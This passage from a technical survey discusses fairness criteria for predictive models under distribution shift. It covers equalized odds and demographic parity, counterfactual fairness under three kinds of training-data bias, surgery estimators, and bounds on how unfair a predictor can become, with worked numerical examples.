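Veitch and colleagues tested the matching on Amazon reviews. In one anti-causal task, they altered the words "the" and "a" so that their spelling, though irrelevant, correlated with the score. Changing the spelling reversed 1.4% of predictions with an equalized odds penalty, compared with 2.8% for the best model with a demographic parity penalty. In another such task, they predicted the product category and swapped positive and negative adjectives. The demographic parity penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps than no penalty did.

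Matton and colleagues instead enforce invariance at prediction time, by editing the input. They trained language models to tell attorneys from paralegals using short biographies in which occupation was strongly associated with gender, then reversed that association in the test data. The average AUC was 0.27, far worse than guessing. They then had another language model write a male and a female version of each biography and averaged the predictions, which raised the AUC to about 0.93. Models trained on balanced data reached 0.94. The method works without retraining if the editing model can change gender without changing anything relevant to the occupation.

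### Fairness defined as stability

Taturyan and colleagues define fairness as stability, whereas the work above defines fairness separately and derives stability from it. For equal opportunity, they vary a group's share of the people with Y = 1 while holding P(X | Y, A) and P(Y) fixed. The resulting target distributions belong to Makar and D'Amour's family. The overall hit rate stays constant exactly when equal opportunity holds, just as the overall rate of positive predictions stays constant exactly when demographic parity holds.

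The definition needs no causal graph, but it assumes that the features keep the same distribution given outcome and group. It also concerns an error rate rather than the loss, so a model that detects only 10% of illness in every group counts as perfectly stable.

Taturyan and colleagues therefore also control the level of the rate. They combine classifiers trained on different group mixes and require the overall rate to stay near a chosen value as the mix varies. In a test of the demographic parity version, they trained on income data from California and predicted incomes in 11 other states with different racial compositions. The rate of positive predictions stayed closer to the chosen value with their method than with the alternatives. It still varied somewhat, because the states differ in more than racial composition.

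### When the group changes how the disease looks

Makar and D'Amour acknowledge that some diseases look different in different groups. For example, the same heart condition produces very different electrocardiograms in children and adults. The graph then needs an arrow A → X*, and P(Y = 1 | X*) no longer satisfies separation in general. Equalized odds still keeps the risk constant if P(X | Y, A) is fixed, but it may do so by making predictions worse.

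Suppose a disease leaves a visible sign in 90% of ill adults and 60% of ill children, never in well people, and nothing else in the image helps. A model that flags everyone with the sign has a higher hit rate for adults than for children. Unless it also flags children without the sign, it can equalise the rates only by ignoring a third of the adults who have it. Its overall hit rate is then 60% in every target setting. The original model's overall hit rate varied with the share of adults among the ill, but was never below 60%.

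*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* calls such a difference between groups a presentation shift. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), a paper on medical imaging, suggests that unnoticed presentation shifts may help explain why some methods for reducing bias have failed.

Even the first result fails if the disease's appearance within a group changes between settings, because the average loss in each of the four cells can then change. The Colombian skin photographs showed this kind of change.

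### When the disease becomes more common

As shown earlier, equalized odds can still hold when the disease becomes more or less common, but the risk changes. In the shadow example, the rule that ignores sex is wrong about 20% of ill people and 10% of well people, so its overall error rate is 13% when 30% of patients are ill and 16% when 60% are. Makar and D'Amour note that a suitably reweighted risk would stay constant.

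*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* shows how to estimate the new error rate without outcomes from the target. If a fraction π of patients is ill, the rule flags 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) of them. If it flags 52% of patients in the target, π must be 60%, which determines the error rate. When hit rates differ between groups, the same calculation works within each group. In the paper's simulations, the equalized odds gap stayed near 0.03 as illness rates shifted, while the demographic parity gap rose above 0.2.

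*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a paper on software for testing models on changing mixes of data sources, derives the same dependence on P(Y). It describes predictors with this property as robust to changes in P(Y | A), but such changes usually alter P(Y) too. For example, if pneumonia becomes more common among women and nothing else changes, it becomes more common overall, so the target is outside Makar and D'Amour's family.

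## Three kinds of biased training data

Makar and D'Amour look for a predictor whose risk is the same across a family of targets. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) considers a single target, the population as it would appear without the bias that distorted the training data. The predictor that fits the biased data best may do worse in that population than one that ignores group membership, so fairness need not reduce accuracy.

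They use counterfactual fairness as their criterion, partly because it resembles a legal standard. In the 1987 case McCleskey v. Kemp, the US Supreme Court held that a racial disparity was not enough to prove discrimination without evidence that "racial considerations played a part".

### The three graphs

In each graph, the sensitive attribute A affects some of the features, and N stands for the rest. The graphs differ in how A becomes associated with the outcome Y in the data.

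With measurement error, the data record the outcome wrongly more often in one group than in another. For example, a predictor of reoffending learns from recorded crime. In the example's causal graph, N → crime → recorded crime ← race, race affects whether a crime is reported and prosecuted, but not whether a person commits one.

With selection on the label, the outcome and the group both affect who appears in the data. For example, people with a disease are more likely to have laboratory tests, and so are wealthier people. The graph is N → disease → tested ← wealth, though the arrow between N and the disease can also point the other way. Among people who were tested, poorer people are more likely to be ill than wealthier people, because illness was more often the reason for their test.

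With selection on predictors, the features and the group affect who appears in the training data, but the outcome does not. For example, a bank has repayment records only for its own customers, and people's finances and group both affect whether they choose that bank. The causal graph is repayment ← finances → customer ← group.

### The "purely spurious" assumption

Anthis and Veitch assume that the association between A and Y is purely spurious:

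Y ⊥ X | N, A.

Once we know a person's group, the only features that help predict the outcome are those that the group does not affect. Two further assumptions are that changing the group would not change the outcome, and that the group shares no causes with the other variables.

This assumption rules out any feature that A affects and that also carries its own information about Y. Past convictions, which Anthis and Veitch list among the predictors of reoffending, probably violate it. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, race affects the number of convictions, but within each group, people with more convictions are probably still more likely to reoffend. The assumption would hold only if N already contained all the information that convictions provide about future crime.

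It can also be unclear which features belong in N. Anthis and Veitch imagine a Black defendant and ask what would have been different had he been white. In that case his parents, also white, might have raised him in the same neighbourhood or in another one. If the neighbourhood would have changed, a fair predictor cannot use neighbourhood as a feature.

Counterfactual fairness may leave a predictor few features to use. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, such a predictor can depend only on features that are not downstream of A. If every feature is downstream of A, the predictor must make the same prediction for everyone.

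### Why the fair predictor can be the most accurate

Let f* be the counterfactually fair predictor with the lowest risk in the biased source. The theorem states that no predictor, fair or unfair, has a lower risk in the unbiased target if the bias is

- selection on predictors, or
- selection on the label, with the outcome equally common in the source and the target.

The loss must reward accurate probabilities, as squared error does.

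A counterfactually fair predictor can use only N, so f* is the source's P(Y = 1 | N). In the target, no selection links A to Y, so once N is known, A and the features it affects give no more information about Y. The best predictor in the target is therefore the target's P(Y = 1 | N). We still have to show that these two probabilities are equal.

Under selection on predictors, N blocks the path between Y and selection. Once N is known, selection gives no further information about Y, so P(Y | N) is the same in both settings. But N also blocks the path between Y and A in the source, so the best unconstrained predictor there uses only N, as the fair predictor does. With enough data, ordinary unconstrained training would find the fair predictor.

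Under selection on the label, Y blocks the path between N and selection, so P(N | Y) is the same in both settings. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | N) is proportional to P(N | Y) · P(Y), so it is also the same if P(Y) does not change.

That condition fails in the laboratory example, where ill people are more likely to be tested. Suppose 30% of tested people are ill but only 10% of the population is, and a sign appears in 80% of ill people and 10% of well people. Among people with the sign, 77% of those tested are ill, compared with 47% in the population. A rule that flags everyone with the sign misclassifies 11% of the population, while a rule that flags nobody misclassifies 10%. A developer who knew how common the disease was in the population could correct the predicted odds.

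The theorem does not cover measurement error, so it does not apply to the paper's own example of reoffending. Fairness makes the predictor treat the groups alike, but it does not correct the errors in the labels. Suppose 20% of crimes in group a and 50% in group b go unrecorded, and the groups are equally large. Someone with a 70% chance of committing a crime then has a 56% chance of a recorded crime in group a and a 35% chance in group b. A fair predictor gives such people in both groups the average, 45.5%. It ranks people correctly, but with a cut-off of 50% it predicts that these people will not commit a crime, even though their true chance is 70%.

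Under some conditions, a fairness constraint does overcome such errors. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) studies data that under-represent a disadvantaged group and wrongly mark some of its positive cases as negative. Training with equal opportunity can recover the best classifier, for example if the group makes up at most a third of the population and random noise affects fewer than a quarter of the true labels. Equal opportunity suits this bias because, as in the earlier example of under-recorded illness, losing positive cases at random leaves the measured true positive rate unchanged. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the result to any distribution in which the best classifier is itself fair and sufficiently robust.

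### Matching each graph to a group metric

Veitch and colleagues had already used d-separation to match graphs with fairness criteria. Anthis and Veitch do the same for their three graphs, so that a group metric can serve as a test of counterfactual fairness.

| Bias | Path between N and A | Matching metric |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Blocked, because Y is a collider | Demographic parity |
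| Selection on the label | Open, and passes through Y | Equalized odds |
| Selection on predictors | Open, and does not pass through Y | Calibration within groups |

Demographic parity has a practical advantage under measurement error because it does not use the faulty labels. Metrics that use them can be badly misleading. In one experiment in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), researchers increased the bias in the labels of face images from 50% to 75%. Measured against those labels, the performance gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%.

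The match with calibration can fail, which the paper does not mention. Under selection on predictors, Y is independent of A given N, but calibration compares people with the same prediction, who may have different values of N. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a medium or high income, and 70% of medium earners and 95% of high earners repay. If half of the approved customers in group a have a medium income, but 80% of those in group b do, then 82.5% of approved customers repay in group a and 75% in group b. The rule is not calibrated, even though it uses only income, which the group does not affect here. The match does hold for a score equal to P(Y = 1 | N).

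### Meeting the metric without being fair

Anthis and Veitch state that a predictor that meets the matching metric is also counterfactually fair. Their proof shows the reverse, that a counterfactually fair predictor meets the metric. Getting from the metric to counterfactual fairness relies on faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly. Such cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence in nature, but training with a penalty for violating demographic parity favors predictors that satisfy it, and cancellation is one way to do so.

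Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, gives an example. Group membership affects a test score X, which is normally distributed in each group. The predictor measures how far a person's score is from their own group's average, in standard deviations:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A.

This predictor has the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation ρ between a person's actual score and the score that person would have had in the other group. No data can reveal ρ, because nobody has both scores. If ρ = 1, everyone would have the same relative position in the other group, so the predictor would be counterfactually fair. But if ρ = 0.5 and a college admits everyone above their group's average, an applicant one standard deviation above that average would have had a 28% chance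 of rejection as a member of the other group.

Silva was replying to Rosenblatt and Witter's *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022), which proves that any predictor that satisfies demographic parity can be "trivially modified" into a counterfactually fair one. The proof treats the prediction as an unobserved background factor that A does not affect, and bases the final prediction on that factor. Silva objects that this confuses a mathematical construct with a real cause. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they choose the causal model themselves, and that demographic parity may not imply counterfactual fairness when the model is given in advance. Their theorem therefore shows that the predictor is counterfactually fair under some causal model, but not that this model describes the world. Anthis and Veitch start from a given graph, so Silva's example is a problem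 for their converse.

The two sides largely agree that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in simple cases. The implication holds if nothing confounds or selects on A and the predictor uses only background factors. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for a model of university admissions without confounding. The converse also holds under strong assumptions. For example, if group membership shifts everyone's score by the same amount, so that X = αA + e, a predictor can recover e by subtracting αA from X. But Silva points out that no experiment could distinguish this model from one in which e itself would change with the group.

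Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that no set of independences guarantees that any minimum share of people would keep the same prediction if their group changed. For example, if a predictor accepts half of each group, changing everyone's group might alter nobody's prediction or everybody's. Failing the matching metric is therefore evidence against counterfactual fairness if the graph is right, but passing it is only weak evidence in favour. Veitch and colleagues had claimed only that training with such penalties gives "(partial) counterfactual invariance".

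### The experiment on income data

Anthis and Veitch tested their results on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person has a high income. They assigned people at random to two equal groups and changed the recorded race of 80% of group 1 to "Other", so that group membership affected a feature. They used the resulting data as the unbiased target, then produced three biased training sets by applying each kind of bias to members of group 1 with a fixed probability.

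The naive predictor used all the features and the group. The counterfactually fair predictor ran the naive one twice for each person, once for each group, and averaged the results, weighted by each group's share in the target. The table compares their accuracy with that of a predictor trained directly on the target.

| Bias | Naive, source | Fair, source | Naive, target | Fair, target | Trained on target |
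|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection on the label | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

Under measurement error, the fair predictor scores nearly six percentage points lower than the naive one when tested on the source, but almost two points higher in the target. It still does much worse than the predictor trained on the target, as one would expect if it has learned from faulty labels. Under the two selection biases, the naive and fair predictors differ by about one point or less in the target. They do not differ at all under selection on predictors, because ordinary training already ignores the group there.

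The fair predictor also met the matching metric in each case, with gaps of less than half a percentage point. Its gaps on the other metrics ranged from 8 to 82 points.

The researchers created each bias to fit its graph, so these results show that the method works when the graph is right. The simulated group also had no effect on income and changed only one feature, so removing its influence discarded little useful information. A real attribute such as race or sex may affect most of the features.

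### The case against causal fairness constraints

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) considers a college that has a limited number of places and sees each applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation and test scores, and better-prepared students are more likely to graduate. The people who set the admissions policy all want more graduates, but they differ in how much weight, if any, they give to admitting more students from an under-represented group.

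The researchers simulated 100,000 applicants and found the best policy under each of several causal definitions of fairness. In every case, another policy would have produced both more graduates and more students from the under-represented group, so everyone involved would have preferred it, however much they cared about diversity.

Counterfactual fairness did especially badly, because it allowed only a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance. The proof is short:

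1. Take the combination of race and score with the highest chance of admission, p.
2. Counterfactual fairness requires these applicants to have had the same chance, p, if their race had been different. Their scores would then have varied, so this chance is an average over the scores in the other group.
3. No chance is higher than p, so the average can equal p only if everyone in the other group has a chance of exactly p.
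4. The chance of any remaining applicant must also equal an average over that other group, which is p.

The argument assumes that people with any given score could have had any other score if their race had been different.

In an invented example, a lottery admits fewer students from the smaller group and produces fewer graduates than selecting well-prepared applicants. A college has 250 places for 800 applicants from group a and 200 from group b. Half of group a and 30% of group b are well prepared. Well-prepared students graduate 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time. On average, a lottery admits 50 students from group b and produces 171 graduates. If the college instead admits all 60 well-prepared applicants from group b and 190 well-prepared applicants from group a, it can expect 225 graduates.

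Most of the other definitions fail for a different reason. The efficient policies admit people above a cut-off for their group, and Nilforoshan and colleagues show why this is a problem using a causal version of equalized odds. This definition requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not. With two groups, the number of places and one of these conditions fix both cut-offs, so the other condition can hold only by coincidence. They prove that for almost every possible distribution, everyone would reject any policy that satisfies the definition in favour of some alternative. A similar result holds for ordinary equalized odds, so the problem is not specific to causal definitions.

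There are exceptions. If race changed every applicant's score by the same amount, the college could use cut-offs that differed by that amount and still be counterfactually fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues doubt that real effects are so uniform. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, a counterfactually fair policy could use age but still not test scores.

### Where the assumptions differ

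The two papers are consistent. In the graphs of Anthis and Veitch, the group has no effect on the outcome, and the features that a fair predictor discards add no information about the outcome once N and the group are known. In the admissions example, race affects preparation and therefore graduation, so the association is not purely spurious. The test score is the college's only evidence of preparation, and race affects it, so N is empty.

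Anthis and Veitch judge success by accuracy in a population without the bias. Nilforoshan and colleagues judge it by the results of decisions about scarce places in the existing population, and their calculations treat the distribution of graduation outcomes as known. If a college's records misstated who graduated, a policy optimised on those records could be the wrong one.

Silva separates predictions from decisions. Counterfactual fairness restricts the information a predictor may use, and was never meant to guarantee an efficient allocation of places. A college could start from fair predictions and then set a minimum intake from a particular background. This answers part of the objection, but in the admissions example the restriction leaves almost no information for those predictions. Silva's fair predictors would use the score each applicant would have had in each group, and the college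 sees only one of these. Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraint, include the value of diversity in the objective and choose the policy with the best expected results.

### Accuracy about which outcome?

Later studies still reach different conclusions about how much fairness reduces accuracy, largely because they measure accuracy on different outcomes. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure it on the observed outcome and conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. They remove the group's influence along one causal path at a time and measure how much the error grows.

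A version of their linear example with simple numbers shows how. Let the groups be equally large, let each noise term have variance 1, and let

W = A + noise, Y = A + W + noise.

The best predictor, A + W, has a mean squared error of 1. Removing the direct effect of A leaves W plus a constant, with an error of 1.25. Also removing the indirect effect through W gives everyone the same prediction, with an error of 3. A predictor based on W − A would satisfy demographic parity with an error of 2, because it keeps the part of W that does not come from the group. But it offsets the indirect effect with an opposite direct effect, which Plečko and Bareinboim do not allow. Their stricter definition therefore accounts for half of the increase in error from 1 to 3.

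In an analysis of US government employees' salaries in 2018 census data, none of the constraints reduced the error. Removing the direct effect of gender reduced the pay gap the most per unit of added error.

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, reach the opposite conclusion by measuring accuracy in an imagined fair world, where the sensitive attribute has no effect on the outcome. Both groups have the same outcome rates in that world, so demographic parity, equalized odds and equal predictive values can all hold at once. This is one of the exceptions to the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues proved. Leininger and colleagues transformed data to approximate this world, and found in simulations and on US mortgage records that enforcing fairness no longer reduced performance.

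The check on the mortgage records is weaker because the transformed data could not be compared with the true fair world, as it could in the simulations. Any transformation that removes the link between group and outcome allows fairness to be enforced with little loss of accuracy, whether that link came from faulty records or from real differences in repayment.

This distinction matters to a lender. If the records misstate who repaid, a fair predictor may be closer to the truth. If people in one group default more often because of discrimination, a predictor made for the fair world will underestimate their risk. Silva gives the example of a business owner who faces prejudice from the local community. A counterfactually fair score may help the owner get a loan, but the prejudice still makes the business more likely to fail. Silva suggests that governments or charities could share the cost of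 such failures, for example through tax incentives for banks, so that it doesn't fall mainly on the borrower.

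## When no set of features qualifies

Singh and colleagues' search returns no solution if every set of features violates one of its two assumptions, as in the intensive-care example. The modeller can then look for another kind of stable predictor or accept a weaker guarantee, such as an upper limit on how unfair a predictor can become.

### Keeping a variable whose mechanism changes

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, consider a hospital that wants to diagnose lung cancer (Y) from chest pain and aspirin use. The causal graph has these arrows:

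- smoking → Y and smoking → aspirin. Smoking causes lung cancer, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease. The records do not show who smokes.
- Y → pain and aspirin → pain. Cancer causes pain, and aspirin relieves it.
- C → aspirin. Hospitals prescribe aspirin differently.

Aspirin is a collider on the path C → aspirin ← smoking → Y, so using it as a feature opens the path. Pain is downstream of aspirin, so using pain opens the path too. Only the empty set separates C from Y, and a predictor without features predicts the same risk for every patient.

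The researchers' alternative, the surgery estimator, uses both features but removes the unstable link between them and the outcome. Imagine that someone assigned aspirin to patients without regard to whether they smoke. This intervention, written do(aspirin), deletes the arrows into aspirin, including the one from C. The risk of cancer would then be

P(Y | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(Y) · P(pain | Y, aspirin).

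The symbol ∝ means we rescale the results for Y = 0 and Y = 1 to add up to 1. Both factors on the right are the same in every hospital, and we can estimate them from source records. The predictor still uses aspirin to interpret a patient's pain, but no longer as evidence that the patient smokes.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Half of the patients smoke, and 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have cancer, so 20% of all patients have it. In the source, 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers take aspirin. In the target, 20% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers do. Among patients with cancer, 60% of those who take aspirin and 80% of those who don't have pain. Among patients without cancer, the figures are 10% and 40%.

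For a patient who takes aspirin and still has pain, the surgery estimator gives

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

in both hospitals. The actual share of such patients with cancer is 68% in the source and 49% in the target, so the estimate is the same everywhere but exactly right in neither place. The table compares the average squared error of three predictors. The last column gives the highest error that any prescribing policy could produce.

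| Predictor | Source | Target | Worst policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from pain and aspirin | 0.126 | 0.144 | 0.150 |
| Surgery estimator | 0.129 | 0.135 | 0.144 |
| No features | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

The surgery estimator is slightly worse than the ordinary predictor in the source and better in the target. Its error still varies because the method guarantees only that the formula stays the same. The ordinary predictor does fairly well here because a yes-or-no variable can change only by a limited amount. In the researchers' simulations, where the effect of smoking on aspirin could grow without limit, the error of ordinary regression rose quickly outside the range of the training data, while the surgery estimator's error appeared constant.

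For other graphs, the procedure is as follows:

1. List the variables that C affects directly, and intervene on all of them.
2. For each subset of the remaining features, check whether source records are enough to calculate the resulting distribution of Y. They may not be if there are unobserved common causes. An existing procedure, the ID algorithm, settles this from the graph.
3. Among the distributions that pass, choose the one that predicts best on held-out source records.

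Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that if this search fails, no surgery estimator exists. They also prove that the search succeeds whenever some set of features separates C from Y. It therefore works in every case where feature selection can keep a predictor accurate, and in some other cases too.

It can succeed even when C affects the outcome directly, in which case no feature set qualifies. The estimator then drops P(Y) and keeps only P(pain | Y, aspirin), which amounts to assuming that half of all patients have cancer. For the patient above, this gives a probability of cancer of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1) = 86%, far too high if cancer affects 20% of patients. A hospital that knew how common cancer was among its patients could put P(Y) back.

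The researchers also tested the estimator on records of hourly bicycle rentals, using a graph they drew themselves. They predicted rentals in one season from data on the others. The surgery estimator had the lowest error of four methods in three of eight tests and the highest in two. In the worse of those two, its squared error was 54.8, compared with 47.7 for ordinary regression.

### Three levels of stable prediction

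*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) sorts stable predictors by how precisely they can remove an unstable arrow from the graph.

1. Conditioning means choosing which features to use. It can block an unstable path only by including or leaving out whole variables, which often blocks useful paths as well.
2. Intervening, as in the surgery estimator, deletes all the arrows into a variable.
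3. Counterfactuals, which are values that a variable would have had under other circumstances, can delete a single arrow.

Suppose pain is measured by a score and aspirin lowers it by three points in everyone. Adding three points to the score of each patient who takes aspirin gives the score the patient would have had without it. The adjustment deletes only the arrow from aspirin to pain. The adjusted score is stable, and in this example it leads to the same predictions as the surgery estimator.

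The second and third levels differ when a variable has both a stable and an unstable link to the outcome. Suppose a disease raises a test result by an amount that varies between hospitals, and an unrecorded gene affects both the disease and the test. Intervening on the test removes both links. The result the patient would have had without the disease is still linked to the disease through the gene. But to calculate that result, we would need to know whether the patient has the disease, which is what we are trying to predict.

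The three levels are nested, so a stable predictor at one level also exists at every higher level. But the higher levels require more assumptions. Source data can always determine a conditional distribution, but not always an interventional one. Counterfactuals also require assumptions about the form of the equations, such as aspirin having the same effect on everyone.

Stability can also reduce average performance. In one experiment, two models of bicycle rentals were trained on one season and tested on the other three. The model with all the weather features had an average squared error of 51 in the new seasons. A model restricted to humidity and wind speed, which had passed a test for stability, had a higher average of 58, but its errors spanned a range of 35, compared with 105 for the first model. The restricted model would suit a user who cares more about avoiding a very bad result than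 about the average.

### Whether surgery preserves fairness

The theorems about the surgery estimator cover only prediction, and its predictions can become unfair even though the formula does not change. In the cancer example, suppose a hospital flags patients whose estimated risk is at least 50%, which means those who take aspirin and have pain. In the source, 65% of patients with cancer take aspirin, and 60% of those have pain, so the hospital flags 39% of patients with cancer. Suppose these percentages are the same for women and men.

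In the target, doctors prescribe aspirin mostly to men, so 80% of men with cancer take it but only 20% of women with cancer do. The rule now detects 48% of cancers in men and 12% in women, so it badly violates equalized odds, which it satisfied in the source.

Fairness does carry over in the version with a pain score. The adjusted score doesn't depend on who takes aspirin, so its distribution among women with cancer is the same in both hospitals, and the same holds for the other groups. More generally, a surgery estimator preserves fairness if its predictions depend only on quantities that C does not affect. The modeller has to check this separately.

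A surgery estimator would not solve the intensive-care problem, even if the type of unit had no direct effect on the length of stay. Accurate predictions there required earlier diagnoses and treatments, which differ between units, and the estimator would use them too.

### How far unfairness can grow

In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) take a trained predictor and calculate how unfair it could become if the target differed from the source by no more than a stated amount.

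Their simplest bound concerns demographic parity when the outcome becomes more or less common in each group but people with a given outcome keep the same features. For group g, let q be the share of people with Y = 1, t the true positive rate and u the false positive rate. The predictor flags a share

t·q + u·(1 − q)

of the group. In this kind of shift t and u stay the same, so equalized odds is unaffected. If q changes by some amount, the share flagged changes by t − u times that amount. If q can change by at most B in each group, then

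gap in the target ≤ gap in the source + B_a·|t_a − u_a| + B_b·|t_b − u_b|.

In the earlier example of 200 patients, the model flagged 50% of group a and 20% of group b, a gap of 30 percentage points. Its true and false positive rates were 80% and 20% in group a, and 50% and about 6% in group b. If the rate of illness may change by up to 10 points in each group, the gap in the target is at most

30 + 10 × 0.60 + 10 × 0.44 = 40.4 points.

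The gap reaches this limit if illness rises by 10 points in group a and falls by 10 points in group b. If illness rises by 10 points in both groups, the gap is only 31.6 points.

Chen and colleagues point out that the bound is looser for more accurate predictors. A perfect predictor has t = 1 and u = 0, so the share of people it flags changes by as much as the share who are ill. A predictor that flags people at random has t = u, so its gap does not change.

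A second bound covers changes in the features. Let w(x) be the frequency of features x among members of a group in the target, divided by their frequency in the source. If the predictor flags a share β of that group in the source, the share in the target can differ by at most

√(β(1 − β) · Var(w)),

where Var(w) is the variance of w in the source. Adding this amount for both groups to the source gap gives the bound. The proof rests on the fact that the change in the share flagged equals the covariance between w and the prediction, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations.

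Suppose a rule flags people with high exposure to flu, who make up half of each group in the source. In the target, they make up 60% of group a and 40% of group b. In both groups w takes the values 1.2 and 0.8, so its variance is 0.04, and the formula gives √(0.25 × 0.04) = 0.1, or 10 points per group. The gap can therefore grow from 0 to at most 20 points, and in this example it reaches 20.

Chen and colleagues present this bound for covariate shift, in which P(Y | X, A) stays the same. Their proof doesn't use that assumption, because demographic parity does not involve Y, so the bound also holds when P(Y | X, A) changes.

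The paper's formula for applicants who raise their scores to pass a lender's cut-off mistakenly omits the square root in the general bound. Suppose scores in each group are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the cut-off is 0.5. In one group, applicants up to 0.2 below the cut-off try to raise their scores, and half of them succeed. Acceptance in that group rises from 50% to 60%. This 10-point rise exceeds the printed formula's limit of 3.3 points but is within the general bound's limit of 18.

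The researchers also tested their bounds on American census data. They trained models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and measured demographic parity between women and men. For models trained on 2014 data and applied to 2018 data from the same state, the first bound was higher than the actual change but of the same order of magnitude. For models moved between states, the second bound was useful only for some cut-offs.

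All such bounds depend on a limit that the modeller has to justify. Chen and colleagues note that when changes affect both the features and the outcome, the modeller cannot simply add their bounds without knowing more about the intermediate distribution.

### Training against a worst-case target

These bounds evaluate a finished predictor. *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Rezaei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) instead gives a method for training one for a particular target setting. It assumes that P(Y | X, A) stays the same while the features and the group mix may change freely. This means that the full set of features separates C from Y, but the fairness assumption may fail.

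Training requires labelled source records, and target records that include features and group membership but not outcomes. It also requires an estimate of how common each combination of features is in the two settings. The researchers describe the training as a game between two players:

- The predictor assigns each person in the target a probability of Y = 1.
- An imaginary opponent chooses the true probabilities so as to make the predictor do as badly as possible. Its choices have to reproduce certain averages from the source data, such as the average of each feature multiplied by the outcome.

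The predictor minimises its loss against this opponent, plus a penalty for unfairness. The loss is the log loss, which punishes confident mistakes heavily.

Without the penalty, this moves predictions toward 50% for kinds of people who are rarer in the source than in the target. It multiplies the log-odds of each prediction by the ratio of that kind of person's frequency in the source to their frequency in the target. If they are a tenth as common in the source, a prediction of 90% becomes about 55%. Reweighting the source data, the usual remedy, would instead give the few source records of such people ten times their normal weight, so the result would depend heavily on chance.

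Fairness is harder to enforce because equal opportunity compares people with Y = 1, and nobody knows who they are in the target. Rezaei and colleagues first use a robust model with no fairness penalty to estimate how many such people are in each group. They then adjust the penalty until the gap is zero under the outcomes the opponent chooses. The true outcomes may differ from these, so the gap in the real target may not be zero.

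They tested the method on four public datasets and created three shifts of increasing strength in each by sampling people unevenly. In 10 of the 12 tests, their method had the smallest average gap in true positive rates of the seven methods compared. In four of those 10, its prediction error was also no higher than the best alternative's.

On the COMPAS dataset, which has records of 6,167 defendants and used race as the sensitive attribute, the method had the lowest gap at every strength of shift, and its error remained among the lowest as the shift grew. But at larger shifts the best fairness penalty was close to zero, and the robust method without one did almost as well. The researchers conclude that the shift they created happened to favour fairness, so this result is weak evidence for the fairness part of the method.

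On a dataset about drug use, the gap was large under the weakest shift, and the results depended strongly on the estimated frequencies. The researchers estimated these from only two summary variables per person. Frequencies are difficult to estimate when there are many features, which may limit the method's use on hospital records.

### Bounds from a graph of the selection process

A modeller may know little about the target except how people were selected into the source data. *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* (Zhu, Galhotra and colleagues, 2022) uses a causal graph of this selection process to limit how unfair a predictor can be in the whole population.

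In the paper's example, six of nine people appear in police records, and a model predicts the risk of crime correctly for those six but wrongly for the other three. The model therefore satisfies equalized odds in the records. But among all nine people, it identifies all three high-risk Black people and only one of the two high-risk white people.

The method considers every complete population that is consistent with the records and the graph, and calculates the range of possible gaps. Suppose that only a person's neighbourhood affects whether the police record them. Within each neighbourhood, the recorded members of a group are then representative of that group. In an invented city with two neighbourhoods, a model flags these shares of residents:

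| Neighbourhood | Black residents | White residents |
|---|---|---|
| North | 40% | 35% |
| South | 20% | 15% |

Without knowing where people live, we can say only that the model flags between 20% and 40% of Black residents and between 15% and 35% of white residents. The difference could be from −15 to +25 percentage points. If a census shows that 70% of Black residents and 30% of white residents live in the north, the overall rates are 34% and 21%, and the difference is exactly 13 points. Partial information about where people live would narrow the range.

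Zhu and colleagues also train predictors so that the whole range stays within an acceptable limit. Without any external data, this can be demanding. In the example, the model would have to flag similar shares of both groups in both neighbourhoods, even if crime rates differed. The researchers report that with limited external data, their predictors were fair and highly accurate, and did better than existing methods that had complete information about the target.

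The guarantee requires the modeller to know and record everything that directly affects selection. If officers also stop people because of their clothing, and the records do not mention it, the people recorded from a neighbourhood may not be representative of its residents. The true gap could then lie outside the range. The range also applies only to fairness, not to the predictor's error.

### Intervals for effects that do not transfer exactly

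Similar ideas apply to the effects of treatments. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a respiratory therapy, tested in city hospitals, that a rural region wants to adopt. Existing theory determines whether one can calculate the therapy's effect in the region exactly. If one can't, or if nobody has collected data there, the theory gives no value for the effect.

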